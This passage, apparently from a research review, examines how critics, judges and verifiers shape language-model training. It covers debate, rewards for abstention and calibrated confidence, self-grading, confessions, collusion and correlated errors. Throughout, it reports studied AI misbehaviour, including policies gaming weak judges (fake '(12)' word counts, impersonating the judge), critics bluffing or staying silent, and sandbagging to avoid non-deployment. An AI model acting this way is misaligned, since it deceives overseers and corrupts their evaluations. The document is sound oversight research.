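Results on individual questions varied widely around the average. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, typically by finding a numerical counterexample. One question asked how many steps a random walk on a tree with *N* arms of length *M* takes on average to reach every point. The policy had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) from one worked example and used it in its program.

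A weak critique tested the formula on two arms of length 1 but miscalculated the walk as 6 steps. The formula also gives 6, so the critique found no contradiction, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 steps for the same case and noted that the formula gives 6. The judge's probability fell to zero.

The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one tip. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. This case does show that the formula is wrong, but the winning critique also got the number wrong. The procedure selected it because it convinced the judge, who had to answer in one word with no room to work through the problem.

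On another question, optimising the critic made the policy less accurate. The program searched for the lowest cost with a method that can miss it, but even the strongest critic could not find an input that broke the program. Its critique gave a "concrete failing case", then said that the program got that case right.

#### Limits of the null result

Arcadia Alignment suggests that the procedure may have put too little pressure on the policy. An optimised critic might start to help only after the policy has learned to exploit the unoptimised one, and in most of these tests accuracy was still rising when selection stopped. A small benefit would also be hard to detect, because stronger selection relies on fewer critiques from the pool, making the estimates noisier just as the critic's effect should become larger. The report therefore leaves the question open.

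The debaters also had no private reasoning, because it would have cost too much. Even without it, each question with rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. A critic that has to think aloud may list several false faults before it finds the real one, and by then the judge has reason to doubt it. The experimenters let the judge reason on the programming questions, but this made little difference to the effect of optimising the critic.

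A follow-up analysis in the comments found that extra critiques had a large effect by making a solution's score less noisy. They had a minimal effect by giving the critic more chances to find a damaging critique, except on the programming questions with rebuttals. The frozen critic in the main comparison already benefited from averaging over 50 critiques. In a training run that uses only one critique per solution, each reward from a frozen critic would be much noisier.

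### When an untrained critic helps

Elasky and colleagues also used untrained critics when they compared debate with consultancy, and their results suggest when such a critic is good enough. The judge saw the whole problem in both cases.

They scored verdicts by macro-F1. The F1 score for correct answers is 2*ps*/(*p* + *s*), where *p* is the share of the judge's acceptances that are right and *s* is the share of correct answers it accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for rejecting incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts nearly everything scores badly. The last column shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict.

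| Debater and judge | Solved alone by each | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge's checking, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% to 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% to 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (*p* = 0.23) | 82% to 31% |
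| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (*p* = 0.93) | 67% to 53% |

The three large gains are statistically significant, although the first shrank to 7.3 points when the experimenters simplified the judge's instructions. Giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the code problems, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit.

In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with debate and rejected correct ones about as often as without it. For a policy trained on these verdicts, the expected gain from answering correctly rather than incorrectly would rise by about 0.07 to 0.10, because wrong answers would be rewarded less often.

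Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. The pairs that gained differed from those two in whether the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and in whether the judge checked the critic's claims.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later described the condition differently, as a minimum level of judge capability. The results from the five pairs fit both explanations, because the pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

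Under either explanation, a developer could test a frozen critic before training begins, but only on the starting policy's answers. If training leads the policy towards errors that the critic misses, the critic could lose its advantage over the judge, so the developer would have to repeat the test during training.

### What might reconcile the results

A frozen critic could look adequate in Arcadia Alignment's experiment and still fail in a long training run. The experiment used best-of-*n*, which can select only from what the model already writes. If a trick for getting past the critic appears in one answer in 1,000, there is about a 5% chance that a pool of 50 solutions contains it. In reinforcement learning, a single success makes the trick more common in the next batch, and it can keep spreading. Impersonating the judge spread this way when DeepMind trained a policy without a critic.

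Best-of-*n* also treats every question separately, so a trick that works on one question becomes no more likely on the next. Training changes a single policy that answers every question. If a frozen critic's blind spots are as general as Kenton and colleagues think their judge's were, training will favour exploits that work on many questions, and best-of-*n* will underestimate the danger of training against that critic.

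Both arguments also apply to the critic. Long training gives a critic time to find bluffs that work on every question, as happened in the MATH experiment. More optimisation pressure could make a trained critic either more useful or more misleading. A validator largely removes this risk by rewarding only objections it confirms, which may be why training helped *RLAC*'s critic keep finding errors. In a judged debate, better objections and better bluffs could cancel each other out and leave no average gain.

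The critic's initial strength probably matters too. Arcadia Alignment started with a capable model arguing before much weaker judges, so optimisation may have had little to add. *RLAC*'s critic began as a copy of a small policy and often raised mistaken objections, so it had more to learn. DeepMind's frozen critics can't be matched to either case because their strength is unknown.

There is fairly good evidence that a policy can learn to evade a frozen critic, but much weaker evidence that this makes the policy's final answers less accurate. The weaker evidence comes from two HumanEval problems and a preliminary trial reported without numbers.

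### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would train the same policy several times before the same frozen judge, changing only the critic.

| Critic | What the run would test |
|---|---|
| None | whether having a critic helps at all |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | whether a critic can help without learning |
| Frozen copy of a much stronger model | whether strength can replace learning |
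| Copy of the current policy, updated regularly but never trained to criticise | whether the critic only needs to keep up with the policy's skill |
| Trained for the first quarter of the run, then frozen | whether a critic that has learned can safely stop |
| Trained throughout | whether continued learning adds anything |

The policy and critic would need separate networks, so that freezing one doesn't alter the other. The policy would have the same learning rate and number of updates in every run, unlike in DeepMind's main comparison. The problems would have known answers that aren't used in the rewards, and training would continue well past the point where the policy without a critic begins to fool the judge. Each run would need to be repeated several times, because the differences seen so far are only a few points.

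If too little pressure explains Arcadia Alignment's result, the policies with frozen and trained critics should be equally accurate at first and diverge later. If general exploits explain it, the policy with a frozen critic should also get more approval on problems it has never seen, without answering them more accurately. If the critic's strength explains it, the stronger frozen critic should do as well as the trained one throughout. Repeating the runs with a validator in place of the judge would show whether bluffing cancels out the benefits of training the critic.

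Measuring only accuracy would not show the effect on honesty. The experimenters could also ask each policy neutral questions about the same problems, with nothing at stake, as Ren and colleagues' benchmark does for facts, and count how often its submitted answers contradict its neutral ones. Either a critic trained in front of a judge or a frozen critic might teach the policy to submit only answers it can defend, whether or not it believes them.

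## What each signal pays for admitting uncertainty

Training can make a policy more accurate and still leave it overconfident. When a policy is uncertain of an answer, it can guess, hedge or output "I don't know", and training reinforces whichever response earns the most reward on average.

### When approval is the reward

Suppose the reward is the chance that a judge accepts the answer, as in Kenton and colleagues' debates, and the judge accepts only correct answers. A policy that is 10% sure of an answer gets an average reward of 0.1 for giving it and 0 for saying "I don't know", which isn't a correct answer. Guessing therefore gets more reward on average than abstaining at any confidence above zero.

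RLVR creates the same incentive to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response when answers earn either 1 or 0 and abstentions always earn 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that admits uncertainty would tend to rank below one that guesses.

Hedging scores slightly better than abstaining. "Ulm, I'm about 80% sure" gets the same reward as "Ulm" if the judge scores only the place, and less if the judge gives higher scores to confident writing. Either way, stating the right confidence gets no more reward than stating the wrong one, so the reward doesn't train the policy to judge how sure it should be.

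### Charging for wrong answers

A simple remedy is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A policy with confidence *p* then earns, on average,

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 2, the threshold is two thirds. At 60% confidence, answering earns 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the policy does better to abstain. If λ is 1, the same answer earns 0.2 and is worth giving.

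Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, train models with this rule and suggest setting λ by the cost of a mistake. Their examples are 1 for homework help, which puts the threshold at 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts it at 99%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each test question. A threshold *t* needs a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 9 for 90% and 3 for 75%. (They print 2 for 75%, but that is the penalty for two thirds.)

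In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the rule with λ = 1. They trained policies on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages to consult. A language model checked each answer against a reference answer. They describe no updates to this checker, so it was apparently frozen. In a comparison run, abstaining received the same penalty as a wrong answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

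| Reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Giving abstentions zero reward instead of a penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. The two-way reward did more harm when the policy had no documents to consult. It raised the average share of correct answers across four benchmarks from 32.1% to 36.7%, but raised the share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, because the policy guessed where it had previously abstained.

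The policy can learn when to abstain without anyone measuring its confidence. The training algorithm samples several responses to a question and compares each response's reward with the group average. If five responses are wrong, two are correct and one abstains, the average is −3/8, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If five are correct, two are wrong and one abstains, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely.

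Wei and colleagues also tried marking questions in advance as beyond the policy's knowledge if none of 256 sampled answers was correct, then rewarding the policy for abstaining on them. On CRAG, this lowered the truthfulness score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the marks staying fixed while the policy's knowledge changed.

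They then varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *s*, answering pays only above a confidence of (1 + *s*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for admitting uncertainty works best, but their truthfulness score uses the same weights as the reward with that value. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a correct one did good, the policy trained with a reward of 0.5 would be better.

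### When the judge makes mistakes

These thresholds assume that the judge is always right. Suppose it accepts correct answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, where *a* is larger, and that an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one −1 and an abstention 0. Answering then pays only if

$$p > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-b}{a-b}$$

The second row below uses the results of Hong and colleagues' test of Math-Verify, and the last two use made-up figures.

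| Judge | *a* | *b* | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Math-Verify | 62.8% | 2.7% | 79% |
| Easily fooled | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Swayed by a bluffing critic | 40% | 5% | never |

Reward hacking can therefore cancel the incentive to abstain. As a policy learns to get wrong answers past a frozen judge, *b* rises, and once it reaches 50%, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining at any confidence above zero. If a critic instead persuades the judge to reject nearly every answer, the policy gets the most reward by always abstaining.

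Wei and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based program. The policy abstained on 96.4% of questions and got the other 3.6% wrong. This would be explained if the program rejected correct answers because of their wording, but they don't report how often it did.

Abstention is closer to honesty than accuracy is, but abstention and honesty can conflict. When λ is 2, a policy that assigns 60% probability to Ulm gets a higher reward for saying "I don't know" than for answering "Ulm," although the honest reply would be "Ulm, but I'm only 60% sure."

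### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the policy for that kind of reply. In their method, called RLCR, the policy states an answer and a confidence *q*. It earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is correct and −*q*² if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the average reward is

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% earns 0.36, stating 100% earns 0.20 and stating 0% earns nothing. Guessing still pays, since an answer with a 10% chance earns 0.01 with the right confidence attached, but the policy earns most by admitting that it is a guess.

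The reward for correctness has to stay, because a policy rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Some common scoring rules can still favor deliberate mistakes even with the correctness reward included. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer stated with an accurate 60% confidence earns about 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake stated with 0% confidence.

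Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. The frozen evaluator was a program that compared each answer with the known one. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

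| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR policy's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers, 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tests. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would have the same calibration error. RLVR made the policy far more accurate on HotpotQA, but the policy still stated almost complete confidence in every answer.

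Most of RLCR's benefit came from the reward. Prompting the RLVR policy to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR policy still had a large calibration error of 0.21 on the other tests, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to estimate the RLVR policy's confidence. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. They suggest that RLCR may generalize better to new tests partly because its confidence estimates had to adjust as the policy improved, but they didn't test this explanation. The results measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about honesty.

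### When one false claim loses

A critic that attacks the weakest claim creates a different incentive. Suppose that it finds every false claim, so the policy wins only if everything it wrote is true. A biography contains seven claims that the policy holds with 95% confidence and one that it holds with 60%. If the claims are independent, the chance of winning is

$$0.95^7 \times 0.6 \approx 42\%$$

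Leaving out the doubtful claim raises the chance of winning to 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Leaving out one of the others as well raises it to 74%. Every claim that is less than certain lowers the chance, so no answer does better than an empty one unless the rules require some length or content.

*RLAC* fixed the number of sentences, but a policy can fill a fixed length with its safest facts, and the reader gets no sign that it left anything out. When *RLAC*'s policy trained against a frozen critic, it made fewer claims despite the fixed length.

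Rewarding longer answers solves only part of the problem. If a biography earns one point per claim, but only when every claim is true, adding an eighth claim raises the expected reward only if the policy's confidence in it exceeds 87.5%. For a twenty-first claim, the threshold is above 95%. Scoring each claim separately, with 1 for a true claim and −λ for a false one, would keep the threshold at λ/(1 + λ) whatever the length. Kalai and colleagues likewise suggest that counting errors would be natural for long answers, instead of treating one falsehood as total failure.

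Hedging doesn't solve the problem either. If the validator ignores the word "possibly", the policy loses for a hedged mistake just as it does for an unhedged one. If the validator accepts "possibly born in New York" as true, the policy can get any false claim accepted by adding "possibly". To reward the right amount of doubt, the validator would have to score the stated confidence.

*RLAC*, the prover-verifier games, and the debates at DeepMind and on MATH all trained policies against critics, but none appears to have reported the policy's calibration, how often it abstained, or whether the critic made it less sycophantic.

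### A policy that grades its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to rewarding honesty with an evaluator that keeps learning. The policy writes a mathematical proof, then lists the proof's faults and grades it. A verifier, a language model that scores proofs, gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier's grade supplies 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how close the policy's own grade is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it lists are real. If the written assessment fully passes the check on its listed faults, the rewards are as follows.

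| Verifier's grade | Policy's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns more than denying it, but a correct proof earns far more than either, so the policy can't do well by writing bad proofs and admitting their flaws. But the reward doesn't encourage the policy to express partial confidence. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to its proof being complete and a 40% chance to a fatal flaw. Giving itself full marks earns 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 on average from the self-assessment, compared with 0.12 for claiming the middle grade. The policy therefore earns more by reporting the likelier grade without revealing its doubt.

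Shao and colleagues trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had graded. At first, it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while citing faults that didn't exist, much as critics in debates raise made-up objections. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the cited faults were real, and included its score in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's assessments, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained as accurate as before.

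The verifier was adaptive between rounds. In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then trained the policy against it. The policy's hardest new proofs became training data for the next verifier. In the last two rounds, repeated automated checks replaced the human graders. Shao and colleagues say that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Before the self-assessment training, a policy asked to write a proof and assess it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. After the training, its grades were useful for choosing between proofs. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the final verifier gave significantly better scores to the proofs the policy graded highest than to its average proof. On contest problems that the policy failed to solve fully, it typically identified the real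 faults.

This is promising evidence about honesty, because the policy reports its own failures. But Shao and colleagues give no calibration error or rate of missed faults, and they don't compare the result with a frozen verifier. The improvement could come from rewarding self-assessment, from updating the verifier or from both.

### Rewarding a confession separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get more reward for admitting that it cheated.

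In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the policy broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the policy had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained the policy against a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The judge was apparently frozen, since OpenAI describes no updates to it. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The policy learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whether or not it had 12. As training went on, the judge caught a smaller share of these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the policy eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

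Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* how one weak judge could reward both cheating on a task and honestly confessing to it. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick. The trick gets more reward on average. A false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest confession can identify the exact trick, which makes the confession easy to check. If the judge accepts that confession more than half the time, confessing gets more reward than lying.

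This argument resembles OpenAI's case for debate, except that the policy supplies the evidence against itself. It works only if the policy can detect what it did wrong. Most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, so the method is least useful when a policy is sincerely overconfident.

In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Policies that had misbehaved became more likely to call the behaviour a failure, instead of saying they were unsure whether it had happened. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The policy had been told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so because of that rule. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline, but a confession that leaves out the motive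 is not fully honest.

These experiments measure honesty more directly than the others, because they compare a policy's behavior with its own report of that behavior. Confessions don't make the original answer more honest, so a user who never sees the confession still gets the false word counts. Barak and colleagues also warn that a confession may cover only the faults the policy is asked about.

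## Collusion and shared errors between critic and answerer

A critic can point out a fault that the policy doesn't admit. But the critic may stay silent, either because silence earns it more reward or because it doesn't recognise the fault. A critic that recognises a fault and approves the answer anyway is being dishonest. If the policy and the critic share a false belief, both can be honest and still be wrong, and changing the rewards won't make the critic report a fault it doesn't recognise.

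### When silence pays

If the policy earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*, the game is zero-sum, so hiding a fault cannot raise their combined reward. That changes if the critic also earns a bonus *b* for agreeing with the answer. A developer might add this bonus to discourage false objections, since DeepMind's critic never earned more by agreeing than by objecting falsely. The table uses a bonus of 0.3 and assumes that the judge accepts any answer the critic agrees with.

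| What happens | Policy's reward | Critic's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic agrees | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| The critic objects and the judge upholds the objection | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The critic objects and the judge overrules it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the judge upholds an objection with probability *p*, objecting earns *p* on average. Agreeing earns a bonus *b*, so the critic does better to object only if *p* > *b*. With a bonus of 0.3, it does better to stay silent about a real fault if the judge would uphold the objection 25% of the time, but to raise a false objection that the judge would uphold 40% of the time. The bonus therefore removes unconvincing objections, whether they are true or false. A penalty for overruled objections has the same effect. If the critic loses *c* for each one, it gains by objecting only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*).

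The threshold assumes that only the critic's own reward shapes its behaviour. If training maximised the sum of both rewards, agreeing would always be better than objecting, even when the judge was certain to uphold the objection. DeepMind used one network for both roles but scored each critique only by 1 − *r*, and the critic became more hostile during training.

### Critics paid for better answers

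Some critics are rewarded for helping a policy improve its answers. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained such critics on mathematics problems. The policy answers, reads the critique and revises its answer, and a program checks both versions against the answer key. The policy and the critic started from the same base model but had separate weights, and the policy stayed frozen while the critic was trained.

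The experimenters tried three rewards that depended on the policy's answers. The first gave 1 if the revised answer was correct. The second also subtracted 1 if the original answer was correct. The critic can't influence the original answer, so this creates the same incentive as the first. Both rewards made critics too conservative, and they corrected few of the policy's errors. The third gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a correct one but only 0.2 for leaving a correct answer correct. Its critic fixed more errors but also led the policy to abandon more correct answers.

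For example, suppose that objecting to a wrong answer leads to a correct revision 30% of the time, that objecting to a correct answer makes it wrong half the time, and that silence leaves the answer unchanged. Let *w* be the chance that the answer is wrong. Under the first reward, objecting raises the critic's expected reward if 0.3*w* > 0.5(1 − *w*), which means *w* is above 62.5%. Under the third, it does so if 0.3*w* > 0.1(1 − *w*), which means *w* is above 25%. The first critic would therefore stay silent about an answer that was 60% likely to be wrong, while the third would object to one that was only 30% likely to be wrong.

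None of these rewards is for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. Critique-RL therefore starts by rewarding the critic only for judging correctly. It then adds a reward for a correct revision and keeps the judgment reward at a lower weight. The table compares Critique-RL with two earlier methods, Retroformer and CTRL, which reward the critic only for the policy's results, using Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems.

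| Critic's training | Policy's accuracy after revision | Critic's verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitating sample critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Retroformer | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The policy originally solved 36.9% of the problems, so a critic that labeled every answer wrong would have been right 63.1% of the time. The critics from Retroformer and CTRL were only slightly more accurate than that, although their critiques helped the policy.

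These figures all measure correctness, and they show that a critic rewarded for the policy's success can become more helpful while remaining poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They don't show collusion, because the policy was frozen and couldn't learn to cooperate, and the conservative critics may not have recognised the errors they didn't flag.

### One model in both roles

Using the same model as author and judge can weaken the judge's opposition to the author, even without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, and separately GPT-4, play both roles in editing 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which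 gave four versions of the experiment. Three human graders then scored every essay using the same marking guide as the judge.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that hadn't seen the conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were less inflated.

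Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge misread the marking guide in the same way because they were the same model. It's also possible that the judge gave the author credit for following its advice. The experiment never used different models in the two roles, so it can't show how much the shared weights contributed. Shared weights weren't enough by themselves, since the fresh copy had them too and didn't inflate its scores. The evidence is about essay quality, not correctness or honesty, and both models tested are now old.

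Two copies of a model might also coordinate covertly, but neither of these experiments tested for that.

### When neither model recognises the error

Suppose the policy and the critic each get a share *e* of questions wrong, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The chance that both are wrong about the same question is

$$e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

The first term is the chance if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra chance from what they have in common. Dividing by *e* gives the share of the policy's errors that the critic misses. The results for *e* = 0.2 are as follows.

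| Correlation (ρ) | Both wrong | Share of the policy's errors that the critic misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% |

With a correlation of 0.6, a critic that is right about 80% of questions misses two-thirds of the policy's errors. An independent critic that missed half of them would do better, though it might also raise more false objections. Making both models more accurate may not help the critic catch a larger share of errors. If *e* fell to 0.1 while ρ rose to 0.8, both models would be wrong on only 8.2% of questions, but the critic would miss 82% of the policy's remaining errors. On the questions both got wrong, the critic would be no more useful than the critics that Elasky and colleagues found were no better than their judges.

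If the critic doesn't point out an error, the judge may not catch it. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small language models as judges and found that roughly 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best judges were accepting wrong answers.

The formula treats a critic that is wrong about a question as one that accepts the policy's wrong answer. But the critic might reach a different wrong answer and object anyway, so the important measure is how often models make the same mistake.

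### How similar models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

These percentages aren't values of ρ, because they exclude questions that only one model got wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the reason two models agree hardly matters when one of them is the critic, because it will still agree with the other's wrong answer.

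Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement on errors was 13.5 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face. Kim and colleagues also had each model mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the errors they shared as correct.

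Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*_obs is how often two models agree and *c*_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%, of them. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of only its top choice.

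Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This is partly because more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

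Across 12 pairings, a larger model trained on a smaller model's labels also improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues caution that these are correlations. To prove that similarity causes lenient marking, they would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

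Newer evidence is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The models answered separately, so they could not have spread errors through discussion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one decision model, Jev. Human raters' errors or unwritten conventions could explain some of this.

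By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found little overlap in the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking whether research reports and coding work met written requirements. The overlap was 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, independent models with 20% error rates would overlap by 11%, and models with the same error rates and a correlation of 0.6 would overlap by 52%, so the reported figures suggest a weak correlation. The models differed in strictness. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions on coding tasks as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Models may differ more in errors of this kind than in which tempting wrong facts they choose.

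All of these results measure correctness or agreement with human ratings, and none of the studies trained a critic against a policy.

### Whether models favour their own text

A copy of the policy might also be a lenient critic because it prefers its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles without telling them who wrote each one. The models disproportionately favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised this accuracy above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its own text, the more it preferred it. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognition causes the preference.

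Later work questions how much of the effect is favouritism. A model may prefer its own answer because it is better, or because the question is hard and the model is choosing almost at random. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own inferior answer with how often it picks a similarly inferior answer from another model, and counts only the difference as self-preference. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty.

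It matters whether a critic accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. A model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

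Whatever led a model to a mistake can mislead it again when it checks the answer, so this effect doesn't require favouritism. The effect is good evidence against using an unmodified copy of the policy as the critic. That evidence concerns correctness, and it doesn't show whether training the critic would reduce the effect.

### Training on the majority answer

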